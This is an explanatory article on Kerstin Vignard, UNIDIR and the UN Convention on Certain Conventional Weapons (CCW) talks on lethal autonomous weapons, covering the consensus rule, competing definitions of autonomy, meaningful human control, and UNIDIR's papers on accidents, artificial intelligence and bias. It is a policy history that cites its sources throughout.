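# Kerstin Vignard and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

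## The Geneva talks and Vignard's place in them

Kerstin Vignard is an arms control specialist who was deputy director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva from 2012 to 2021. From 2013 she led the institute's work on autonomy in weapons. In November 2013 governments agreed to start talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. States still have not agreed on a definition.

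Only states make decisions in those talks, and UNIDIR has no vote. Its work mattered because most governments had little of their own to say at first. Angela Kane, who was the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs when the talks began, recalled in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that few countries had a national policy in 2014 and that many of the less technologically advanced ones came with questions. Many delegates, she wrote, lacked the legal and scientific background to argue forcefully, and many missions in Geneva had few staff besides the ambassador. These delegations needed someone to explain the subject, preferably someone who was not also seeking their support.

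### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, which made the CCW an obvious place to discuss lethal autonomous weapons.

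The protocol that speakers on LAWS cite most is the one on blinding lasers. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had fully developed the weapon, and supporters of a ban on LAWS treat it as proof that the CCW can act early. Costa Rica made the comparison outright in 2016, according to Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*. (Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. Her reports are the fullest public account of the early meetings, and they come from a participant with a goal.)

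The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a mandate, a report or a new protocol. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so states opposed to a treaty on LAWS could be outvoted there. In a Carnegie Council article, Kane treats this difference as the main reason those states wanted to keep the subject in the CCW.

States have twice got round the consensus rule by negotiating outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's first review conference produced only a weak protocol on landmines, so Canada launched separate negotiations that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. In 2006 the CCW failed to deal with cluster munitions, and Norway began the process that led to the 2008 convention banning them. Wareham called the CCW "a useful incubator" in both cases and named talks in another forum as one route to a ban on LAWS if the CCW stalled. But a treaty made elsewhere binds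 only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those two. The CCW includes the major military powers but lets any of them block an agreement, and this trade-off underlies every later argument about where to negotiate.

### From the 2013 mandate to the first formal group

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council, and several of the states that replied asked for the CCW to take up the subject. On 15 November the CCW's parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the next May. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) reproduces the meeting's mandate, which was only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The chair would report under his own responsibility, so no government had to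 endorse the report.

Two more informal meetings followed, and then a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is the CCW's usual body for more formal work.

| Meeting | Chair | States attending | States calling for a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal meeting, May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France | 87 | 5 |
| Informal meeting, April 2015 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 90 | some |
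| Informal meeting, April 2016 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 94 | 14 |
| GGE, November 2017 | Amandeep Singh Gill, India | 84 | 21 |
| GGE, April 2018 | Amandeep Singh Gill, India | 82 | 26 |

The figures for the informal meetings come from Wareham, and those for the GGE come from Kane's Carnegie Council article. The 2014 count is slightly uncertain because Wareham's 2014 report has 87 in one place and 86 in another.

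At the informal meetings, outside specialists opened each session and governments then responded. In 2014, for example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin debated his colleague Noel Sharkey. Arkin argued that well-designed machines could behave better in war than human soldiers, and that a ban would be premature, though he supported a moratorium while states worked out what they were regulating. By the end of the 2015 meeting, 58 states had expressed a view, and about a dozen wanted a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

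The 2016 meeting had a stronger mandate, which allowed participants to agree by consensus on recommendations to the CCW's review conference that December (UNODA 2016). They recommended that states "may decide to establish" a GGE. They also had to agree on how to describe the role people should play in the use of force. Many delegations spoke of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the campaign group Article 36. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The agreed text refers to "appropriate human involvement", which Biontino called a rapprochement and Wareham called awkward. Delegations presumably accepted it because each side could read its own view into it.

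The review conference created the GGE. Any state may attend, even if it has not joined the CCW, as may international and non-governmental organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE LAWS)*. In its *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2016), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had asked for four weeks of meetings in 2017, but states granted two. The first session was postponed from April to August and then cancelled because several states, most notably Brazil, had not paid their dues, according to the Campaign's *Concern from the United Nations* (2017). Brazil had apparently paid nothing since 2010.

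The GGE met for one week in November 2017, about a year and a half after the last substantive talks. Gill wanted a shared understanding of the technology before anyone discussed remedies, and compared the task to making a correct diagnosis. The group concluded that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, continues to apply, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the discussion should continue. The first two points restate existing law. According to Kane's account for the Carnegie Council, most states were dissatisfied with the lack of ambition and urgency. She also noticed that few AI specialists attended in April 2018, although 116 robotics and AI pioneers had signed an open letter in August 2017 offering the talks technical advice. As far as she knew, nobody had accepted the offer.

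### What states wanted

Support for a pre-emptive ban grew steadily, but mainly among states without large arms industries. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for one in 2014. Others, including Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua, had joined them by 2016. They argued that a prohibition is easiest to reach before armies have bought the weapon and come to depend on it. China joined the list in April 2018, but it wanted to prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave states free to develop them.

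Other governments, including Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey in 2016, thought existing law was sufficient. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review whether each new weapon would be lawful, and several Western states described how they do so. The weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and Zambia objected in 2016 that such reviews were not enough. The United States also argued that more autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and Israel made a similar argument. Both were still willing to talk. The American delegate Michael Meier, in an opening statement that the State Department published as *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016), looked forward to further discussion and to recommendations for possible future work. In November 2017 the United States,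 the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel and Turkey all opposed a ban, which any one of them could have blocked under the consensus rule.

Some states between these camps wanted something new but not a ban. In 2017, France and Germany proposed that the CCW agree on a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither legally binding. They thought a prohibition was premature because the weapons did not yet exist. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement pointed to blinding lasers, and they were right that the CCW had already banned a weapon at that stage of development. But autonomy is a feature of many systems rather than a single device, so states may find it harder to define what to ban.

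Not every country fit neatly into one camp. The Netherlands, which considered the existing law adequate, announced in 2016 that it would not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control. It could not support a moratorium either.

### UNIDIR and Vignard's posts

The General Assembly established UNIDIR in 1980, two years after France proposed it, and decided in 1982 that it should be autonomous. Its statute took effect in 1985, according to a United Nations summary of its activities. The founding ideas listed in its anniversary brochure (UNIDIR, 2020) include the right of all states to take part equally in disarmament talks and the need for independent, evidence-based knowledge. Together, these ideas come close to describing UNIDIR's role in the LAWS talks, where only a few delegations had weapons engineers and lawyers to support them.

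The institute may publish research, bring people together, brief delegates and speak in the meetings. It can also help a chair who asks. In 2016, during separate UN talks on nuclear disarmament, it wrote a background paper and presented findings at the chair's request, as its director reported in the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2017). It cannot join in or block decisions because it is not a party to the convention.

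UNIDIR set itself a further limit in its work on autonomy. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a notice for a briefing during that year's meeting, describes the project's aim as giving policy-makers concepts with which to think and decide, "rather than offering specific policy recommendations". UNIDIR's status did not require this, and the same director's report describes recommendations as part of the institute's work on the UN's disarmament forums. The restraint was useful in a consensus forum because a delegation could borrow the institute's concepts without taking a side. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, may have borrowed from UNIDIR in 2016 when it spoke of "the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies", the exact title of UNIDIR's project.

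UNIDIR's weak point was its funding, which comes mainly from voluntary contributions by governments. Its director warned that states were less and less willing to pay for the institute itself, although funding for particular projects was growing. Canada, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands supported the autonomy project. All four took part in the talks, Germany chaired two of the meetings, and none was among the 14 states calling for a ban in 2016. The project therefore depended on governments with a stake in the outcome, though this is not evidence that they steered the research.

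Vignard came to this work after watching diplomats in Geneva negotiate the treaty banning nuclear tests. She was there on a practicum for her master's degree at Syracuse University and was considering a career in public health. In the Maxwell School's *What's in a Name?* (2018), an alumni profile, she recalled how skilful the negotiators were and "how much personalities really matter". She graduated in 1996 and talked her way into a job at UNIDIR, where she ran the institute's projects and publications and edited its journal, *Disarmament Forum*. A career profile on The Org, a website of organisation charts, lists her at UNIDIR from 1997 and as its deputy director and chief of operations from March 2012 to July 2021.

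The exact months come from that secondary profile, but better sources support its outline. The 2018 alumni article calls her deputy director and says she had led the autonomy work since 2013, and the programme for UNIDIR's *Cyber Stability Conference* (2020) still lists her under the institute in September 2020. She also advised UN expert groups on cybersecurity. Groups on that subject had agreed three consensus reports by 2015, so she would have known a consensus process that did produce agreed texts.

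According to The Org, Vignard moved in October 2021 to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as a senior analyst working on international norms for emerging military technologies. The Org also lists her as a non-resident senior fellow at UNIDIR and a research scholar at the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* that the laboratory runs the institute jointly with the university's engineering school.

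### Who spoke for UNIDIR

None of the lists of statements from the meetings up to 2016 names Vignard as UNIDIR's speaker. The institute made a statement on the first day of the 2014 meeting, but Wareham's report on that meeting does not identify who delivered it. In 2015 the speaker was Jarmo Sareva, UNIDIR's director, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015). (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.)

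The UN's recording log for April 2016, UNOG's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), shows that UNIDIR spoke on the second morning for nine minutes and 39 seconds, the longest intervention of that session. The log lists speakers from organisations only by organisation, so it is unclear whether the speaker was Vignard. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) includes a woman speaking for UNIDIR in the session on LAWS that December, who could have been Vignard or one of her colleagues. It is also unclear who, if anyone, spoke for the institute when the GGE first met in November 2017.

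Vignard was also not one of the outside specialists whom the chairs invited to open the sessions. She is not listed among the presenters in 2014 or 2015, or among the 12 women Wareham names from the 34 invited experts in 2016. Her absence is weak evidence about her influence, because a project leader can shape an institute's statement without reading it out. She may well have helped to draft all of UNIDIR's plenary statements, but the lists do not show whether she did, so it is safest to attribute the statements to UNIDIR.

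## The 2014 framing paper and the problem of definition

In 2014, the project that Vignard led published its first paper, UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. The eleven-page paper grew out of a three-day meeting that March, two months before the first informal meeting of experts. The eleven participants came from fields that included human rights, ethics, artificial intelligence and military strategy. Among them were Vignard; Heyns, whose report had brought the subject to the Human Rights Council; Richard Moyes of Article 36; and the computer scientist Kristian Hammond. The Netherlands and Switzerland provided funding.

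The paper names no author, and there is no way to tell which passages, if any, Vignard wrote. UNIDIR takes sole responsibility for the paper's views, and the participants may have disagreed with parts of it. The paper lists the policies then under discussion, from a ban to waiting, without choosing between them.

### Functions before definitions

In 2014 people usually described autonomy as a spectrum, with remotely controlled weapons at one end, fully autonomous ones at the other, and automatic and automated weapons in between. UNIDIR found the spectrum unhelpful beyond the remote-control end because governments, manufacturers and experts put the same weapon at different points on it. Its example was C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Many reports described C-RAM as automatic, while others claimed that a person was involved in every engagement.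 Britain's Royal Air Force had called its Brimstone anti-armour missile "fully autonomous" in 2003, although armies already widely used "fire and forget" missiles.

UNIDIR proposed that states treat autonomy as a characteristic of a function rather than as a kind of machine. A weapon may navigate by itself, for example, while a person chooses its targets, and operators may be able to switch the autonomy on and off. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a weapon is autonomous without naming the function.

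Functions also differ in how much they trouble people. Autonomous navigation is generally acceptable, target selection makes some people uneasy, and the decision to use force causes the most concern. UNIDIR advised states to start by naming the functions that worried them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, had done this at its own expert meeting the same month. It used the term "critical functions" for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

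UNIDIR argued that definitions could come later, if states needed them. Several incompatible definitions already existed, and reconciling them would take a long time. UNIDIR also warned that if states settled too early on a definition based on technical features, others could easily get round it, presumably by building weapons that fell just short of the threshold. Discussing functions first would show what a later definition had to cover.

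### Seven variables and two settings

Naming the function is not enough, because other facts about a weapon and its surroundings affect how much its autonomy matters. UNIDIR listed seven variables, which it took from an unpublished paper by Hammond:

- **Goal-satisfying actions:** whether the system generates its own goals and plans, and whether it seeks approval before acting.
- **Predictability:** how well people can foresee what it will do.
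- **Communication:** how often it is in contact, and how far it has to interpret imprecise instructions.
- **Depth of reasoning:** how complex its reasoning can be.
- **Sensors and synthesis:** how finely it can tell objects apart and combine data from different sensors.
- **Bounds on location or environment:** where it can operate, and how complicated that place is.
- **Functions:** what it can do, such as navigate, target or release a weapon.

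The variables affect one another. A simple environment requires less reasoning, for example, and makes a system more predictable.

To show how they combine, UNIDIR first suggested that people might readily accept highly autonomous underwater systems for use against sea mines, because those surroundings are remote, uncluttered and slow to change. It then turned to weapons already in service: C-RAM, the close-in systems that defend ships against missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome air defences. These weapons operate with very little or no real-time human control, but they are defensive, attack objects rather than people, and work in uncluttered surroundings. The US Navy has used one of them, Phalanx, since 1980, and UNIDIR took the lack of debate over such weapons as evidence that people accept them.

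A highly autonomous weapon would probably get a very different reception if it were used in a city, where civilians and their buildings are mixed with legitimate military targets and the scene changes quickly. The weapon would need sensors that could distinguish many more kinds of object and deeper reasoning, and its behaviour would be harder to predict.

The critical functions are the same in both settings, since Phalanx also selects and attacks targets without further human input. The targets and surroundings differ, so a list of critical functions cannot by itself identify the weapons that should worry states. UNIDIR made this point when it asked states to consider how the variables interact, but it did not weight the variables or specify when a weapon becomes unacceptable. Its evidence that these weapons were accepted is also rather weak, because thirty years without much debate could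 mean that few people outside the armed forces had thought about them.

If acceptability depends on the setting, a government's approval of a weapon for use against sea mines does not cover its use in a port. UNIDIR reported a concern that armed forces would introduce autonomous weapons in uncluttered places and gradually move them to more complex ones, perhaps without a new legal review. Soldiers also tend to modify equipment to get round its safety features.

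### Doubts about the military case and the vocabulary

UNIDIR was fairly sceptical about the military case for autonomy. It accepted that taking the crew out of an aircraft has clear advantages, because the aircraft can stay up longer and its operators are safer. It was less sure of the benefit of removing people from the decision to attack. UNIDIR thought the usual argument, that future wars will be too fast for human reactions, needed much closer examination. It also thought people might accept superhuman speed in a last line of defence but not in a weapon that starts an attack.

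Many armed forces were also centralising decisions, because a badly judged strike can have serious political consequences. Letting a machine choose would work against that. It was not obvious that autonomy would save money either, since a force that needs fewer mechanics may need more software developers, whom private companies also want to hire.

Armed forces acquired such weapons despite these doubts. Several current wars involve autonomous weapons, according to *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Its example is LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that navigates autonomously towards its target and that the United States used against Iran in February 2026. People generally accept autonomy in navigation. By the reasoning of the 2014 paper, the most important fact is who or what chose the target, which the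 commentary does not mention.

UNIDIR also questioned the word "lethal", which is part of the official name of the talks. Read strictly, the word could exclude weapons that attack only equipment, as well as machines that fire rubber bullets or riot control agents. UNIDIR suggested "the use of force" or "the use of weapons in attacks" as alternatives. It expected police forces to use these technologies too, and advised governments to consider domestic use separately because the CCW's mandate does not cover it.

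In the paper, UNIDIR also criticized the shorthand of the "loop". A person "in the loop" has to approve each attack, a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a person "out of the loop" does neither. But someone can be in the loop and contribute very little. People who approve attacks already depend on data that machines have collected and partly interpreted, and Article 36 had asked what a person adds by pressing a fire button whenever a light comes on. UNIDIR thought it might be more useful to ask what kind of decision the person makes, how good it is and who is responsible for it. It also saw promise in the idea of meaningful human control.

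The paper's most general question was whether we would want a weapon to do something if it were able to. Governments could discuss it while experts still disagreed about how fast AI would develop. It also goes beyond the law. UNIDIR observed in 2017 that, if states treat the subject purely as a matter of humanitarian law, nothing in that law prevents them from using an autonomous weapon once the technology meets the legal standards. Someone who believes that a machine should never choose whom to kill would still object. The question lets states raise that objection but does not help them resolve it, and the governments in Geneva wanted different things.

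Vignard made a similar argument under her own name in 2018, when she told the Maxwell School that "fully autonomous weapon systems", "killer robots" and "slaughter bots" were all unhelpful terms. She said that autonomy could apply to nearly any function, and that the question was "which of these functions should remain under human control?" Her description of autonomy is almost the same as the paper's, so she evidently shared its central idea, whoever drafted it. But the paper's question was which functions caused concern, while Vignard assumed that people should keep control of some of them.

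### Whether a definition has to come first

Governments disagreed about how to approach a definition from the first meeting, in May 2014. Japan wanted a common understanding of the definition as the first step, Wareham reported. France called it premature to write a definition but then excluded existing automated and remotely controlled systems, which was in effect a partial definition. The United States cautioned that there were "no clean dividing lines".

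The case for defining autonomous weapons before negotiating on them comes from earlier arms control. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) describes the reasoning that states have to specify an object precisely, as they did with landmines, before they can regulate it. States also reasonably worried that a treaty negotiated without a definition might cover missiles they already owned. But Sauer, who belongs to a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, also thinks some states complained about the missing definition to justify delay.

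Human Rights Watch, another co-founder of the Campaign, made the opposite argument to delegates in April 2015. It said that definitions are always the last thing states agree on when negotiating a weapons treaty, because that is when they decide what to include and exclude. It therefore considered it premature to draft legal definitions, but not to consider a ban. It cited no treaty as an example and appealed to the delegates' own experience. UNIDIR had also recommended leaving definitions until later, but it wanted states to work out what troubled them before they chose any policy, whereas Human Rights Watch wanted them to start negotiating a ban.

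Sauer argues that trying to define LAWS as a category was a mistake from the beginning, because almost any weapon can have autonomous functions and an inspector cannot tell by looking at one how much it depends on a person. States could count tanks or nuclear missiles and agree on a limit, but for autonomous weapons they need a rule about how people use machines. Sauer favours looking at functions instead, and accepts that by this standard autonomous weapons already exist. Israel's Harpy, for instance, waits over an area and attacks radar signatures without human supervision. Some states had tried to avoid this conclusion by classifying defences like Phalanx as "automatic".

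### The definitions on offer

When states created the GGE, they asked it to consider a working definition. UNIDIR published a primer for the group in November 2017, again without a named author. UNIDIR divided the proposals into three approaches:

- **Technology-centred** definitions describe a physical object, as the CCW has usually done. They go out of date quickly, and they cannot separate an offensive weapon from an identical one that its owner uses only for defence.
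- **Human-centred** definitions describe what people must still do. They fit existing law, and delegates without technical training can discuss them, but it may be difficult to test a system that includes a person.
- **Functional** definitions name the tasks that a weapon performs without human intervention. They do not depend on any particular technology, but they may cover weapons already in service.

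The primer recommended that states use all three in order: first agree on the role they wanted people to keep, then identify the tasks that might threaten it, and only then discuss technology. In 2014 UNIDIR had started with functions. The new order was closer to the question Vignard asked a few months later.

It also examined six working definitions, which differ enormously in scope.

| Proposed by | What makes a weapon autonomous | What it would cover | What it would leave out |
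| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | It selects and engages targets, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Very few weapons, perhaps swarms or submersibles without communications | Weapons that people can recall |
| France | It has no human supervision or link to the chain of command, and probably learns by itself | The far end of the spectrum | Existing automatic weapons and anything under supervision |
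| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and can choose a course of action | Systems with advanced cognitive abilities | Weapons that follow predefined rules |
| United States | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human input | Such weapons even if a person supervises them | Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and cyber operations |
| ICRC | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Some existing weapons as well as future ones | Weapons with autonomy only in other functions, such as navigation |
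| Switzerland | It partly or fully replaces a person in tasks governed by humanitarian law | Almost any modern weapon, possibly including decision aids | Very little |

The Dutch, French and British definitions cover few weapons that any government was likely to want, so a ban based on them would have restricted those governments little. The Dutch government itself saw no reason why a state would try to develop a weapon intrinsically outside human control. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article on the US Air Force's Air University website, criticises an earlier version of the British definition for ignoring the weapons actually in development. In 2017, UNIDIR doubted that AI could understand a commander's intent at all. AI systems have since become much better at following loosely worded instructions, so they may eventually meet even the threshold of understanding intent. This illustrates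 UNIDIR's earlier warning about technical definitions.

The Swiss definition, by contrast, is too broad, because most weapons now use computers for something a person used to do. But a broad definition need not lead to a broad ban. UNIDIR suggested that states first define all autonomous weapons, then identify the troubling uses, and then decide what to do about those. This might have reassured governments that feared for their existing arsenals, if they trusted other states not to regulate the whole category.

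A difficulty with functional definitions is that they shift the argument from the meaning of "autonomous" to the meaning of "select". UNIDIR imagined a weapon that searches an area for tanks, helicopters or missile batteries of types stored in its memory. If choosing those types counts as the commander selecting the targets, the weapon would not be autonomous under the American definition, and hardly any weapon would be. A commander could even designate all vehicles in an area as the target.

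The GGE later chose the functional approach. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of elements for a possible agreement, describes LAWS as weapons and components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets, or if its use causes no deaths. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair answered UNIDIR's puzzle more specifically at the group's last session in 2026, saying that a system falls within the description if a person specifies only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

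This does not show that UNIDIR persuaded the group, since the American definition dates from 2012 and the term "critical functions" came from the ICRC. The wording was also provisional, and the draft left room to exclude certain types of system later. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that there was still no agreed international definition. RSIS reported that states were still arguing over lethality that month, and that some wanted the word to refer only to effects on people.

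By August, however, the ICRC (2026) considered the description in the group's draft report "workable and principled". According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the CCW's review conference that November still produced only a commitment to more talks, after opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers. This suggests that the lack of a definition was not the main obstacle to agreeing on rules. The conference also left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, which a better-worded definition could not have settled.

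## UNIDIR's papers and side events for delegates

Vignard's project published nine papers between 2014 and 2018 and held briefings for diplomats in Geneva and New York. UNIDIR's publication list gives the papers' titles and years but no authors. UNIDIR credits the second paper and the papers on artificial intelligence and bias to its Security and Technology Programme. Vignard took part in the expert meetings for the second and fifth papers, and UNIDIR thanked her for her input to the ninth. She therefore contributed to at least three papers, but may not have written any.

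### Meaningful human control

UNIDIR published its second paper, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, in the second half of 2014. Governments and campaigners already spoke of "human control" over weapons. Article 36 had added the word "meaningful" in a commentary on British policy and then promoted the idea in briefing papers for CCW delegates. It wanted people to have meaningful control over individual attacks. UNIDIR noticed that speakers often left out "over individual attacks", so one delegate might mean control over a weapon and another might mean control over each attack. An officer who can switch a weapon off controls it in one sense, but may not know what it will attack next.

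UNIDIR thought the phrase had advantages. It concerns what people must do, so it does not depend on predictions about robotics or AI. Like the human-centred definitions in the 2017 primer, it fits existing law and is easy for non-specialists to discuss. It also leaves room for ethical objections that people tend to push aside in purely legal or technical discussions.

But "meaningful" is subjective. It could mean that an operator has time to exercise judgment, or only time to stop an attack. Some people think operators control a weapon only if they make every critical decision, while others think good design and reliable behaviour are enough, even if nobody approves each attack. Control is also hardest to keep in some of the situations where armed forces most want autonomy, such as when an enemy jams communications. A strict standard might also exclude too many weapons. Paul Scharre of the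 Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had pointed out that many uncontroversial weapons already in service would fail one set of minimum standards from the May 2014 meeting.

UNIDIR compared the phrase with two alternatives. One was predictability, which asks only whether a weapon would reliably comply with humanitarian law. Engineers could try to measure this and compare the result with the record of human soldiers. But test conditions may not match a battlefield, and a program needs data that can stand in for legal judgments. UNIDIR asked whether anyone would accept an algorithm that classified all males between 15 and 45 as combatants. Relying on predictability also assumes that existing law already covers every ethical concern.

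The other alternative was to require human intent behind every potentially lethal attack, which reflects the feeling that nobody should die without a person having intended it. But it is unclear whose intent would count, since designers, programmers and commanders all affect what the weapon does. UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control was broad enough to include both predictability and intent.

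This breadth invites the criticism that the phrase became popular because it was vague. A government that wanted a person to approve every strike could support it, and so could one that considered careful programming sufficient. UNIDIR accepted that the phrase had appealed to people before it was precisely defined, but did not think a precise definition was necessary. Humanitarian law also relies on undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", and a shared phrase gave states a way to start talking. This is a good defence of the phrase as a topic for discussion but a weaker one of it as a rule, because soldiers need to know what a rule requires of them, and UNIDIR itself said states would have to work this out first.

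In 2020, UNIDIR reported that most states wanted human control to mean more than a last-moment chance to abort an attack, but that they were still struggling to define the human role. The GGE's 2025 rolling text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States preferred, with "control", the word Article 36 had promoted. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary with the situation, so the phrase leaves much of the 2014 disagreement unresolved.

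### Accidents, artificial intelligence and bias

The fifth paper, UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), came out the same month states created the GGE. Delegates had mostly discussed who would be responsible if a machine broke the law. UNIDIR thought they were neglecting accidents, in which a weapon harms people nobody meant to harm.

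UNIDIR leaned towards the pessimistic view of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that operators cannot see, and tight coupling leaves no slack, so a failure in one part immediately affects others. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings contradicted their idea of how the plant worked. Extra safety features can make matters worse, since they add more interacting parts and may encourage operators to take risks. Some researchers are more optimistic and believe that disciplined organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, can prevent serious accidents even with very dangerous technology.

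For weapons, UNIDIR gave the example of a machine allowed to attack any unidentified moving vehicle in an area. If an ambulance or a bus full of civilians drove in, the machine would have to recognise that its surroundings had changed. A human supervisor might not prevent a mistake, because people tend to trust automated systems too much and may not understand what a machine is doing in time to stop it. This is a serious problem for meaningful human control, because a person can have formal authority over a weapon without being able to exercise that authority. UNIDIR warned that designers and operators could become "designated scapegoats" for systems they could not control.

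UNIDIR drew its evidence from power stations, space shuttles and autopilots, because armed forces had deployed few weapons, if any, that it considered generally autonomous. This evidence suggests that accidents would happen, but not how often, or whether human soldiers would make fewer mistakes. UNIDIR's point about testing is stronger. Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted considerably more testing. It is hard to imagine testing a weapon in an equivalent way. UNIDIR discussed a ban or moratorium, which it thought unlikely, as well as technical standards. At the least, it wanted delegates to discuss accidents.

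The eighth paper, a primer on artificial intelligence, appeared shortly before the GGE's April 2018 meeting. It addressed the problem that delegates might have very different ideas of what AI could already do, partly because the field changed so quickly between meetings. A few weeks before the November 2017 session, the AI company DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it beat an earlier version by 100 games to zero. UNIDIR explained why this did not mean that a similar program could run a battle. Go has fixed rules and a computer can simulate millions of games, whereas war is unpredictable and opponents try to surprise each other.

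UNIDIR also distinguished intelligence from autonomy. A chess grandmaster whose hands are tied may know the best move but has no freedom to make it. Likewise, making a weapon more intelligent does not make it more autonomous unless people decide to give it more freedom. The primer described all AI systems as limited to a single task or domain. That is no longer true of the leading models, though UNIDIR warned that the primer was only a snapshot.

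The ninth paper, UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), dealt with a word that many people associate with racial or social injustice. Some delegates might therefore have doubted that it mattered for weapons. UNIDIR used "bias" neutrally, to mean any deviation from a standard, and described five sources of it:

- training data that do not represent the conditions of use
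- use of information that the algorithm ought to ignore
- the way the algorithm processes data
- use of the system in a setting for which nobody designed it
- misunderstanding of its output

Its example of a misunderstanding was a weapon that fires on any ship that crosses a boundary. A commander who believes the weapon distinguishes friendly ships from hostile ones will think it is badly biased when it attacks a friendly ship inside the boundary and ignores an enemy just outside, even though the algorithm has done exactly what its designers intended. UNIDIR pointed out that legal reviews of a weapon may miss such problems, because the problems depend on things like the origin of the training data and the commander's own training. It also noted that some biases are useful, as when developers deliberately skew an algorithm to compensate for unrepresentative data.

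### Briefings and side events

UNIDIR's events on lethal autonomous weapons began before the CCW took up the subject. On 23 May 2013 it held a seminar on lethal autonomous robots for human rights and disarmament specialists. That autumn it gave a briefing alongside the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. In December it held an expert meeting on armed drones and robots in international law with the Geneva Academy, an institute for humanitarian and human rights law. The meeting was in Divonne, a French town near Geneva. UNIDIR's annual report (United Nations, 2014) mentions all three events but names no speakers.

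There are better records of five later events:

| Date and place | Subject | Speakers | Vignard's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 October 2014, New York | Human control over weapons | Richard Moyes, Hanne Eggen Røislien, John Borrie | Opening remarks |
| 9 October 2015, New York | Cyber and autonomous weapons | Kenneth Anderson, Patrick Lin, Heather Roff | Introduction |
| 11 November 2015, Geneva | Reasons for developing autonomous weapons | Alexandre Vautravers, Patrick Lin, Kerstin Vignard | Speaker |
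| 11 April 2016, Geneva | Types of risk | John Borrie, Heather Roff, Paul Scharre, Wendell Wallach | None listed |
| 5 October 2017, New York | Bias in machine learning | Cathy O'Neil, David Danks, Amandeep Singh Gill | Moderator |

The agenda for the first of these, UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014), shows that the project was already testing its ideas on other subjects. Røislien, of the Norwegian Cyber Force, was to apply the concept of meaningful human control to cyberweapons, and Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, was to discuss catastrophic accidents, two years before the paper on them. UNIDIR's event pages name Vignard as the contact for the 2014 and 2015 events, so she probably helped organise them.

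The only detailed account of her remarks is *Side Event on Cyber and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Vignard warned that new technologies were developing faster than the international community could agree on laws and norms for them. She also asked whether the separate discussions of cyber and autonomy could draw more on each other. UNIDIR's invitation, *Cyber and autonomous weapons* (2015), gives a practical reason for connecting them: an attacker could hack or reprogram an autonomous weapon without its owner knowing. UNIDIR's seventh paper, in 2017, covered autonomous weapons and cyber operations.

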